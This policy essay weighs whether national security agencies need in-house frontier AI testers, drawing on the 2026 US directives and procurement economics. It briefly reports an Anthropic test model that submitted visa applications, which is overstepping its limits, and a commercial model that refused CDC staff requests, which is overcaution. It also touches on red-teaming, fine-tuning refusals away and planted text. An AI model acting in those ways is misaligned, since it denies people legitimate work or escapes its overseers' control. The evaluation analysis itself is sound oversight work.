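# Whether national security agencies need in-house frontier AI expertise

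## The question and the main positions

National security agencies include defense ministries, armed forces, intelligence services and the offices that protect classified networks. They now use general-purpose AI systems for tasks such as sifting documents, writing software and looking for weaknesses in computer networks. A few private companies build the most capable systems at any given time, which are called frontier models. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the June 2026 White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

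An agency that depends on a frontier AI system has to know what it can do, how it fails and whether the supplier's account of it is true. The people best able to judge this work for the supplier. The question is whether agencies must employ their own specialists who can probe and train frontier models, or can safely rely on outsiders for that knowledge. In this debate, in-house expertise means knowledge that an agency's own employees hold, so a supplier's engineer does not count even if he works in the agency's building every day.

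### How companies make a frontier model

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To make one, a company starts with random weights and uses a training program to find better values. The program feeds the model text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next. The error for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the error is close to zero when *p* is near one and grows as *p* shrinks. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

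The training method is simple to describe but hard to carry out at scale. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One modern AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years, and ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days if they all kept working. In practice, chips fail, the model's error sometimes jumps for no obvious reason, and engineers have to decide quickly whether to continue or go back to an earlier copy.

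The model from this first stage continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. The company therefore fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Part of this material is examples of good answers. Much of the rest consists of tasks that the model attempts many times. A person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the better kinds more likely. At this stage the company also trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

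The next stage is testing, though some of it runs alongside the earlier stages. Engineers run structured tests, called evaluations, of what the model can do and what it tends to do. Others act as adversaries and try to make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Nobody can reliably determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so they have to be tested, and a poorly run test can badly understate them. An agency that sees a low score therefore has to consider that the tester's lack of skill, rather than a weak model, could be the cause.

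Most people with all these skills work at a few companies, because that is where they can practice them. Only those companies regularly pay for the largest training runs, and much of the skill comes from having seen such runs go wrong. The companies also treat their training methods as trade secrets. However, some developers publish their models' weights, which outsiders can use to learn fine-tuning and testing on a much smaller budget. They cannot easily gain experience this way with the newest models or with the first and most expensive stage of training.

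### Four levels of expertise

"AI expertise" covers very different abilities, and arguments about whether an agency needs it often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind. Separating four levels of expertise helps avoid this. Suppose a company offers an agency a model and claims that it finds most of the serious flaws in a given kind of software.

- A **user** can apply the model to his own work, and knows from experience when to distrust the output.
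- A **buyer** can judge the offer. He asks which flaws the company tested on, whether the model had met them in training, how many false alarms it raised and what each search cost.
- A **tester** can check the claim without the company's help. She builds a fresh set of flawed programs, gives the model suitable tools, runs it many times and works out whether a failure lies in the model or in her own set-up. She also looks for behavior that the company did not mention.
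- A **trainer** can change the model. He fine-tunes it on the agency's own code, or, at the far end of the scale, trains a model from the beginning.

The levels of expertise overlap. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. One way to check is to fine-tune the refusals away, so a tester may need a trainer's skills, as well as access to the weights or the supplier's training tools. The cost rises steeply, from a course of a few days for a user to a large computing budget for a trainer.

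Hardly anyone disputes that agencies need their own users and buyers. An agency without a competent buyer cannot write a contract that protects it. People disagree about whether agencies also need their own testers and trainers, who are scarce, expensive, and sought after by the companies whose products they would examine.

### Five sources of knowledge, four proposals

An agency can get frontier AI expertise from its own staff, AI companies, public AI institutes, national laboratories and contractors, or think tanks and other outside advisers who hold security clearances. Public AI institutes are civilian government bodies that test frontier models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

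These sources have different strengths. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the companies and has also evaluated foreign models, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places AI specialists in government and so has an interest in the demand for them. The Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Three of them design nuclear weapons and employ experts on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Among the agencies themselves, Horizon says the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, has one of the government's deepest pools of technical talent in cybersecurity, though testing models is a related but different skill.

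Each of the main proposals in the American debate puts its weight on a different source.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in April 2026 for working closely with frontier AI companies. The appeal is that these companies have the newest models and the people who made them, and a government team working apart from them would spend much of its effort rediscovering what they already know.

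In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense policy think tank, favored concentrating expertise in a civilian institute. If the government can attract only a few good testers, one strong team serving many departments should achieve more than a dozen weak ones, and companies would deal with a single counterpart.

In the same month, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a report on surge capacity that called for a reserve of outside experts for crises. The reasoning is that need peaks in emergencies, which may require far more specialists than any agency could keep busy in an ordinary month, so agencies should find and vet them in advance.

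The fourth proposal goes furthest. A September 2024 Vanderbilt University paper urged the government to build its own public AI capacity so that it would not depend on the companies. On this view, a state that cannot build or modify such systems has to accept the terms of those who can, which puts the people responsible for its defense in a poor position.

A government can adopt several of these positions at once, so the choice among them is mainly about how to divide money and people. But there are also real disagreements, especially about how quickly knowledge goes out of date outside the AI companies. A permanent staff is worth less than a steady exchange of people with industry if testers fall badly behind within a year of leaving a company, but it looks much better if skill in designing tests carries over from one generation of models to the next. Exchange with industry may also weaken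 independence, because the people closest to the companies know the most but may have the most reason to go easy on them. Secrecy favors an agency's own staff, since anyone who tests a model on the agency's real work has to see that work.

### What the United States has ordered

In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives that draw on nearly all of these proposals. The first was Executive Order 14409 of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models cross it. Companies may then voluntarily give the government access to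 such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement.

This scheme needs testers who can write the hacking tasks, run unfamiliar models on them and notice when a result is implausibly low. The president gave the decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and left CAISI's parent body with a consulting role. OpenAI and others have contested that choice.

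The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on June 5 and concerns how the agencies themselves use AI. It covers all four levels of expertise, some much more forcefully than others. For users, it orders a training curriculum. For buyers, it orders faster purchasing of advanced models from several vendors, and contracts that stop a supplier from switching off or degrading a system the military depends on. For testers, it orders standard test methods and a test range for national security uses, and raises the possibility of joint red-team exercises with the companies. For model training, it only gives agencies permission, stating that they "may" customize models or develop AI internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

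The memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities and calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. It doesn't set a number of specialists to hire, and everything in it depends on the money Congress appropriates. It is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The memorandum thus made partnership with industry and a reserve for emergencies official policy, but it didn't support the CNAS idea of a strong civilian center.

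Counted from the two dates of signature, the main deadlines in 2026 fell as follows.

| Task | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws | Treasury, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| Classified hacking benchmark; voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | August 1 |
| Expanded cybersecurity hiring through the federal Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
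| Roadmap for secure computing facilities, with a test range | President's science and budget officials | September 3 |
| Faster purchasing of models from several vendors | Department of War, intelligence agencies | October 3 |
| Security partnerships with willing companies | War, Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | October 3 |
| First steps toward the expert reserve | Office of Personnel Management | October 3 |
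| Curriculum on AI for national security staff | Director of National Intelligence, War | October 3 |
| Standard test methods for national security AI | War (through the NSA), Director of National Intelligence | October 3 |

Officials finalized the framework for access to models by the beginning of August, which seems to have been about on time, but the White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". So at least one important model has gone through, but outsiders cannot judge how good the examination was.

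The tasks due on October 3 are even harder for outsiders to check. White House officials review the test methods before any publication. For the reserve, the White House asked officials only to "initiate efforts" within 120 days, which a few meetings could satisfy. The lack of public announcements is therefore weak evidence of whether officials have completed the tasks.

The Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government for limited terms, began in December 2025 and had hired 10 people in all by early June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That figure predates both the ordered expansion and most of the recruiting drive, so it is too early to judge the program by it. It does suggest that the government was far from having testers to spare when it took on these duties. CISA, one of the three bodies responsible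 for the hacking benchmark, had meanwhile lost about a third of its staff in a year, by Horizon's account.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, the president announced a task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its name, the Super Intelligence Force, follows a September 29 executive order in which he directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day clock (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Its report is therefore due around February 12, 2027.

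Two of its three vice chairs have jobs that bear directly on expertise. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which is responsible for both the Tech Force and the reserve. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. Stan writes that the first case before the force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such reports are of little use to an office where nobody can tell a harmless testing error from a sign of a more serious problem.

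The government has not settled how much checking it will do itself. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the primary vehicle for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. But in an interview a few days before the charter took effect, Kupor said "we're not just going to sit around" and wait for the companies' word, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He had in mind independent auditors who would report to company boards, with officials keeping the ability to verify compliance.

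So far the auditors have made more visible progress than the officials. On December 3 the force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the president in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by January 31. The companies being examined will employ or pay all of these people. Officials who want to verify the findings will need to be able to test models themselves or have access to someone who can. According to Hindustan Times, the charter allows the force's functions to pass to a permanent agency after the 120 days, and that agency would then have to find the testers.

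## Sorting the jobs an agency can buy from those it must do itself

An agency has to understand frontier models for several jobs, including checking what a company's auditors report. These jobs differ too much for one hiring policy to suit them all. An agency that does them all in house will pay for people it rarely needs, while one that outsources them all may find in an emergency that nobody on its staff can tell good advice from bad.

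### Eight jobs that need frontier AI knowledge

Buying a model means writing down what the agency needs, comparing offers and agreeing on terms. Adapting it to a mission means connecting it to the agency's documents and software, writing its standing instructions and, in some cases, fine-tuning it. Much adaptation involves no model training, so good software engineers can often do a large part of it.

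Testing covers both mission use and dangerous abilities. Tests for mission use assess whether the model does the agency's work well enough, for example whether its summary of a thousand intercepted messages leaves out the one that matters. Tests for dangerous abilities assess what the model could do for an enemy, such as finding a way into a power station's control system. A misleadingly low score on a mission test may lead the agency to turn down a useful tool, while one on a test for dangerous abilities may lead it to wrongly believe itself safe.

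Foreign models need assessing too. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model from abroad, but analysts also want to know which chips the developer used, what it is holding back and which armed forces are its customers. Investigating an incident means finding out why a system did something harmful. The cause may lie in the model, the software around it, text an attacker planted for the model to read, or a user's mistake.

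The remaining jobs are helping AI companies protect their model weights from foreign spies and advising leaders in a crisis. A minister may have an hour to decide whether to switch off a system or accept a company's assurance that it is safe. She needs someone who can explain what the evidence supports and how strongly.

The ratings below are rough judgments, and a given agency may have reason to change some of them.

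| Job | Level of expertise | Secret knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying models | Buyer, with a tester for disputed claims | Some: needs and networks | Weeks to months |
| Adapting models to missions | User and buyer; trainer for fine-tuning | Much: the agency's own data | Months |
| Testing for mission use | Tester | Much: real tasks and documents | Weeks, again for each new version |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Tester, sometimes trainer | Little for common hacking tasks, much for weapons and classified methods | Days to weeks |
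| Assessing foreign models | Tester; trainer where the weights are open | None for testing open weights, much for the developer's plans and customers | Days for a first look, months for a full picture |
| Investigating incidents | Tester, sometimes trainer | Much on classified networks | Hours to days |
| Helping to secure weights | Security engineer who knows how companies train and run models | Much: what foreign spies are attempting | Months for defenses, hours during a break-in |
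| Advising leaders in a crisis | Tester who can explain things to laymen | Much | Hours |

The time available for testing can be short. Under Executive Order 14409, testers have to fit all their preparation, runs and repeat runs into 30 days of early access.

### Why governments usually buy, and when they should not

Economists call the choice between doing a job and paying someone else to do it "make or buy". One of their main tools for analyzing it is transaction costs, the costs of writing, policing and revising a deal, as distinct from the cost of the work itself. Oliver Williamson (1999) used them in *Public and Private Bureaucracies* to work out which tasks suit a public agency.

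Markets work well when the product is standard and many firms sell it, because a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. They work less well when one party makes an investment that has little value outside the relationship, which Williamson calls asset specificity. Suppose a contractor spends two years learning an intelligence agency's files and methods. The agency can no longer replace him easily, and he cannot sell that knowledge to anyone else. Since no contract can cover everything, each can exploit the other when circumstances change. Bringing the work in house puts both under one management, which can order a change, but it also weakens incentives and adds bureaucracy. Williamson therefore treats in-house work as a last resort and thinks government should rarely produce what it needs itself. His example of an exception is the Manhattan Project, which had to build the atomic bomb quickly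 during the war.

Williamson reasons differently about what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called sovereign transactions, which include foreign affairs, the military and foreign intelligence. These carry an added hazard of probity, Williamson's term for the loyalty and rectitude with which people carry out the task. A president has to be able to trust the information and assessments he receives, and to rely on officials to carry out his instructions without pursuing aims of their own. Foreign counterparts have to believe that the officials speak with authority. Money damages cannot repair a betrayal or a grossly incompetent assessment on which a president has already acted. Williamson wants flat pay, secure jobs and strict procedure for such work because strong financial rewards would tempt people to shade their answers.

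This argument applies to particular tasks, so it doesn't imply that government employees must do all of the NSA's work. Williamson himself suggests that one could separate defense policy from procurement and privatize the procurement. An assessment that the president will use to decide how to treat a dangerous model is close to the sovereign core, whereas adapting a model to sort travel claims is far from it.

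Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, call Williamson's framework underdeveloped and say that it mostly concerns sovereign administration. They studied water and sanitation, so their criticism weakens his view of ordinary services more than his view of intelligence work. A more serious problem here is that Williamson based his account of staffing on diplomats, whose specialized knowledge often had little value in any other job. A secure career gives such people a good reason to stay, but an AI tester can take most of her skills to a company, so job security alone will do less to keep her.

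### Contracts that cannot specify quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied a narrower problem, which is what happens when the government cannot write down the quality it wants. Their main example was prisons. The manager of a prison can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society is

*B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)

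and the cost of running the service is

*C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*).

Here *c*(*e*) is the money that cost-cutting saves, *b*(*e*) is the harm it does to quality, and *β*(*i*) is the gain from improvements after their cost. Returns to effort diminish. From society's point of view, the manager should keep cutting costs until one more unit of effort saves just enough to cover that effort and the added harm, so that *c*′(*e*) = 1 + *b*′(*e*). A private contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm, so he cuts until *c*′(*e*) = 1, which is too much.

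The contractor also improves quality too little, because he must negotiate with the government over payment for any improvement, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. He therefore stops at ½*β*′(*i*) = 1, when the best stopping point would be *β*′(*i*) = 1. A government employee has even weaker incentives, because he needs permission for any change and his employer could carry out part of his idea without him. If the government would lose a share *λ* of the gain by replacing him, he can bargain for only *λ*/2 of the gain. He does little damage through cost-cutting but doesn't improve much either. In-house work is better when cost cuts do a lot of hidden harm and improvements matter less, or when public employees have reasonably strong incentives.

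Testing for dangerous abilities fits this description closely. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 5 percent of attempts, which may be enough for a patient attacker. If attempts are independent, a contractor who lets the model try twice has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed. With 50 tries, the chance is about 92 percent. Fewer tries cost less, and the contractor's report can look just as thorough. The agency could require 50 tries in the contract, but it can't list everything else a conscientious tester does, such as noticing that a badly configured tool made the model fail.

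The problem is worse than in the model in two respects. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see quality decline, even if it cannot prove this to a court, but an agency without testers may not see it at all. They also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, but a contractor who saves a few thousand dollars on computing time and misses an AI system's serious hacking ability could cause far more harm than that.

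A small amount of in-house skill can let an agency safely buy more of the work. An agency with two good testers can repeat a sample of the contractor's runs, or give the contractor a model whose abilities it already knows and check whether they are found. It can also hire two firms to examine the same model. Hart and colleagues note that competition among contractors typically strengthens the case for buying, if someone can judge between them.

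### Knowing enough to use other people's knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explain in *Absorptive Capacity* why that judge probably needs practice of her own. The term means a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, which they argue depends mostly on what the firm's people already know about the subject. For instance, students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. If they are right, a company's research both produces discoveries and keeps its staff able to follow what others discover.

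Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms' research spending responds to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn. This is indirect evidence that firms with their own research make better use of outside information, and they took the direct finding from earlier studies. People often overstate the work by citing it as proof that a firm must do its own research to use anyone else's. Cohen and Levinthal also expect a firm's own research to add little where outsiders' knowledge is easy to use, so an agency doesn't need a laboratory to buy a writing assistant.

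Cohen and Levinthal make two points in "Absorptive Capacity" that matter for harder jobs. They doubt that a firm can simply buy absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, by hiring newcomers or consultants, because the knowledge has to connect with the firm's own routines and problems. They also argue that even a brilliant insider who follows outside developments is of limited use if none of his colleagues understands him. For an agency, one celebrated AI adviser in the director's office would be a poor substitute for a working group.

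They also describe a trap they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the signs that the field has become important, and catching up grows more expensive the longer it waits. Similarly, an agency with no testers may see no need for any, because it lacks the people who would have noticed what it was missing. An agency can acquire the necessary prior knowledge through regular, hands-on testing, without training a frontier model.

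### Four tests for each job

These arguments, together with the plain fact that crises don't wait, suggest four tests that an agency can apply to each job.

An agency can usually buy work if it can tell soon after delivery, and at a reasonable price, whether the work is good. Adapting a model often meets this test. Analysts can try the adapted model on last year's files, for which they know the right answers, and the agency can withhold payment until the model does well. A report that a model lacks some dangerous ability is much harder to check, because a failure to find the ability looks the same whether or not the testers searched thoroughly.

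**Does the supplier gain from a particular answer?** A company about to release a model gains from a finding that it is harmless, and after an accident it gains if the customer is found to be at fault. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that private companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage such risks for the nation. It also expects companies to lose more by being open as time goes on, so voluntary information sharing will probably become less adequate. The supplier's self-interest is most worrying when nobody else can check its work, and less so when the agency can. Agency employees have interests too. The office that chose a model will not want to find it defective, so the people who test the model should not work for that office.

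**Does the job need secrets?** Contractors and national laboratories have handled secrets for decades, so secrecy alone doesn't require government employees. The agency should consider how much it would have to reveal and how long an outsider would take to understand it. For example, a realistic test of an AI assistant for signals analysts has to come from someone who knows what those analysts do. The agency also has reason to keep some test tasks from everyone outside, because tasks that reach the AI company may end up in its training data, and later scores would then mean little.

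In an emergency, an agency can count only on outsiders it has already cleared and put under contract. According to LawAI and IAPS, even the faster federal hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. A top secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. LawAI and IAPS also judge that keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on staff at competitive pay would cost too much. But the agency still needs a few people who can start work within the hour and know whom to call. If it has prepared, it can bring in more people over the next few days.

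Applied to the eight jobs, the tests mostly divide each job into a part to keep and a part to buy or borrow.

| Job | Keep in house | Buy or borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Buying models | Requirements, comparison of offers, final terms | Market research, drafting |
| Adapting models to missions | Choice of tasks, acceptance checks | Most engineering and fine-tuning |
| Testing for mission use | Realistic tasks, judgment of results | Test software, large-scale runs |
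| Testing for dangerous abilities | Secret tasks, repeat checks on a sample, conclusions for leaders | Most tests that need no secrets |
| Assessing foreign models | Intelligence on developers and their customers | Tests of open-weight models |
| Investigating incidents | Preserving records, first diagnosis, the decision to switch off | Deeper analysis, with the supplier's help |
| Helping to secure weights | Warnings about foreign spies | Engineering of defenses |
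| Advising leaders in a crisis | The advice itself | Second opinions from people cleared in advance |

Advice in a crisis fails all four tests and is the clearest case for using employees. The agency will still want to hear from the supplier, who knows the system best, but it needs an employee present who can question what the supplier's engineers say.

Testing models for dangerous abilities is the hardest job to classify as one to buy or one to keep in-house, because the agency cannot easily check the work and the company has a stake in the result. A trustworthy, shared public institute with no product to sell would remove much of the conflict of interest, and agencies would then do only the testing that requires their secret information. Assessments of foreign models look easier to outsource, at least where the weights are public. However, an agency should be careful about asking an American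 AI company to do them, since the company competes with the foreign developer and may gain if officials see its rival's model as dangerous.

### Do competent buyers get better results?

The case for keeping at least the judging in house depends on the belief that customers who know the subject get better work. Nobody seems to have tested this for frontier AI, but economists have studied it in other kinds of public procurement.

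In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied US federal contracts for services and public works from 2010 to 2015. They linked the contract records to an annual survey of federal employees, covering 96 bureaus in 23 agencies. They measured a bureau's competence by how its staff rated the overall quality of their unit's work.

Competent bureaus tend to take on harder contracts, so a simple comparison of bureaus would mislead. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked highest for competence, yet they had worse delays and cost overruns than the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice, which ranked lowest. The economists instead used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other white-collar staff, which change a bureau's competence for reasons presumably unrelated to how hard its contracts are. Changes in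 contract outcomes after these deaths are therefore better evidence of the effect of competence.

They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a bureau's competence reduces days of delay by 23 percent and cost overruns by 29 percent, and roughly halves the number of renegotiations. If every bureau were as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which ranks in about the top tenth, overruns would fall by about $2.6 billion a year.

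These large effects depend on the assumption, which nobody can fully verify, that the deaths affect contracts only by changing the bureau's general competence. The estimates are about ten times as large as those from a plain comparison, so their size depends heavily on this assumption. The direction of the result seems more trustworthy than its size.

Highway construction provides evidence about technical staff in particular. For *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024) surveyed state transportation officials and road builders across the 50 states and collected the costs of actual resurfacing projects. The survey reached 123 officials and 211 contractors, according to Construction Briefing's *Why contractor consolidation and public cutbacks drive up US road build costs*. Everyone answered questions about the same hypothetical job, resurfacing five miles of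 flat, two-lane road, so their answers were comparable.

States with more highway staff per resident had lower costs, by 16 percent for one standard deviation more staff. A mile cost almost 30 percent more where respondents rated the state's employees neither good nor bad than where they rated them moderately good. States with greater concerns about the cost of consultants also paid more. One likely reason is that poor plans lead to changes during construction, and each additional change was associated with about $25,000 more per lane-mile.

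Liscow and colleagues say clearly that such correlations don't prove cause. Most of the procurement practices they examined showed no relation to costs, and when researchers look at many practices, a few may correlate with costs by chance. Their California data are more persuasive because they allow comparisons between engineers within a single department. Liscow and colleagues estimate that replacing a construction engineer at the 95th percentile for costs with a median one would save about $220,000 per project. In a February 2026 presentation, *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, Liscow added a result from the retirement of California's staff engineers, which put cost savings at six times salaries and benefits.

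NASA's history illustrates how such savings come about. During the Apollo program, most of NASA's money went to contractors, but its own engineers still did some of the design and construction. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, they built the first stages of early Saturn rockets before Chrysler and Boeing took over production. Someone who has built a fuel tank has a fair idea of how long the work should take and is more likely to notice an inflated estimate or a poor weld. The size of the benefit is unknown, since there was no second Apollo program without these engineers for comparison.

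More supervision isn't always better, though. An analysis of 262,857 federal projects, excerpted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019), relied on a budget cutoff above which procurement officers actively oversee contractors and below which they waive most checks. Oversight increased delays by 6.1 to 13.8 percent and overruns by 1.4 to 1.6 percent, and it was most obstructive when the contractor was new to public work. This fits with the other findings if projects benefit from a capable customer rather than from many checks. An agency that responds to its ignorance about AI by demanding more paperwork from suppliers could easily make matters worse.

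### How far roads and services resemble AI

Competence may matter more in AI than in road building, because AI is harder to inspect. An engineer can drive along a new road and drill a sample from it, but a model's worst faults may appear only under conditions that nobody has tried. If expertise saves money on work that is fairly easy to inspect, it is reasonable to infer, though not established, that it is worth even more where inspection is difficult.

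Other differences weaken the comparison. Highway engineering changes slowly enough that a good engineer stays useful for decades, while AI testers may need to spend much of their time keeping up. States also have some choice among builders, with an average of 3.3 bidders per project in Liscow's data. An agency that discovers a serious fault in a frontier model may have few alternatives, and the company may not depend much on the agency's business. The expertise to recognize a bad offer is less useful if the agency has to accept it anyway.

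The economists also measured different outcomes from the one that matters most here. They counted dollars, delays and renegotiations, while the agency worries most about an error it doesn't notice until the damage is done. An agency could get very good at keeping suppliers within budget without getting better at finding out what their models can do.

The studies compare stronger public staffs with weaker ones, or larger with smaller. None of them compares using in-house testers with relying on an outside institute, which is the choice an agency faces. They offer good evidence for having competent buyers, some for keeping technical people who can judge a contractor's work, and none for training models in-house. Decarolis and colleagues also found signs that cooperation among employees explains much of the effect they measured. If that holds for AI, a few expert testers will achieve little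 unless the people who write contracts and run operations listen to them.

### When would a team pay for itself?

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose an agency must choose between an in-house team that costs $20 million a year and outside advice that costs $5 million. Suppose also that the team lowers the yearly chance of an unnoticed serious error by 10 percentage points compared with the advice. For example, a model might drop important warnings, or the agency might wrongly report that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

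The team costs $15 million more, so it breaks even when

0.10 × *L* = $15 million,

where *L* is the loss from one such error. This gives $150 million. If a serious error costs more than that, the team pays for itself, and if it costs less, the agency should take the advice. Real costs of staff will differ, but the number that most needs attention is the 10 points, which nobody has measured.

| Reduction in the yearly chance of an unnoticed serious error | Loss at which the team breaks even |
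|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | $75 million |
| 10 percentage points | $150 million |
| 5 percentage points | $300 million |
| 1 percentage point | $1.5 billion |
| 0.1 percentage point | $15 billion |

Breaking the reduction in risk into parts lets people argue about each one separately. Suppose that a serious error arises in one year out of four, that the team would catch 80 percent of such errors and that outside advisers would catch 40 percent. The team then lowers the risk by 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 10 percentage points, more than the advisers would. If serious errors arise only once in 20 years, that advantage shrinks to 2 points, and the break-even loss rises to $750 million. A serious error in an office that uses AI to draft routine letters would probably cost far less than that, but a single mistake in a command that relies on AI to warn of an attack might cost more.

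An agency that is unsure of the reduction should use its average estimate. If it thinks 1 point and 19 points are equally likely, it should use 10, and the break-even loss stays at $150 million. Averaging the break-even losses for 1 and 19 points instead would give almost $800 million, which would greatly understate the team's value.

This calculation leaves out some possible benefits of a team, which may also get better prices or help the agency adopt a good model sooner. Some losses, such as deaths or a war that begins by mistake, are hard to value in dollars, but the agency must still choose even if it puts no value on them. If the agency also keeps the outside advice, the team adds the full $20 million to its costs, so with a further reduction of 10 points the threshold becomes $200 million.

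The quality of the alternative matters as much as the quality of the team. If the outside advisers in the example caught 70 percent of serious errors instead of 40, the team's advantage would shrink from 10 points to 2.5, and the break-even loss would be $600 million. The same agency could therefore be right to hire a team if its only alternative is to rely on the supplier, and right not to if a capable independent body will test the model for it.

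## Relying on the AI companies

An agency with no testers of its own depends on the company that sells a model for much of what it knows about that model. There are good reasons to accept this, since AI companies have most of the skilled people and computing power, as well as the records of each training run. If a model keeps mistranslating Persian military terms, the company can look up which Persian texts it learned from and train it further. An outsider with only the finished model can run more tests but has to guess at the cause.

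Working closely with a company can also give an agency more time to study a new model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. It gave roughly 200 vetted partners access and didn't release Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public until June 9, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. An agency that studied only public models would have started about two months later than one with early access.

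Engineers at a company that the government has already cleared can start at once, while a government office may need months to hire anyone. But the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before it let the company support top secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, accepts that the government depends on technology it cannot replicate. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, he argues that the government should manage this dependence through contracts, rival suppliers and its own means of checking the models. He thinks an agency can rely on companies to build the models and still judge them itself.

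### The forms that reliance takes

Agencies usually come to rely on an AI company through a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, for help using AI across the department. Agencies also get models indirectly, through contractors that build them into larger products such as Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system.

Some companies make special versions of their models for governments. Anthropic has supplied one called Claude Gov since March 2025. The need for it became clear at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some of the staff's requests. Claude Gov has fewer restrictions. It also scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring software cannot block anything.

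Companies also brief officials. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use Mythos. A briefing takes little time or money, but officials learn only about what the company thought to test and chose to disclose.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* distinguishes three kinds of access to a model: using a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, and receiving a model for security testing. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to all the models, but did not say which ones it already had or whether any company had given it an unreleased one.

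Agencies rely on AI companies most closely when they use forward-deployed engineers, who are employed by the supplier but work inside the customer's organization. These engineers can adapt the model to the agency's tasks and notice when someone is using it badly. Much of this skill is hard to write down, so the agency may lose it when the engineers leave unless its own staff have worked beside them.

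| Form | What the agency gains | What it loses if the company withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the company's servers | The newest version, with no hardware to run | All use, possibly within hours |
| Copy on government systems | Use that the company may be unable to see or stop | New versions and repairs |
| Pre-release access | Time to prepare defenses | Early warning |
| Briefings | A quick account from the people who made the model | News of coming models |
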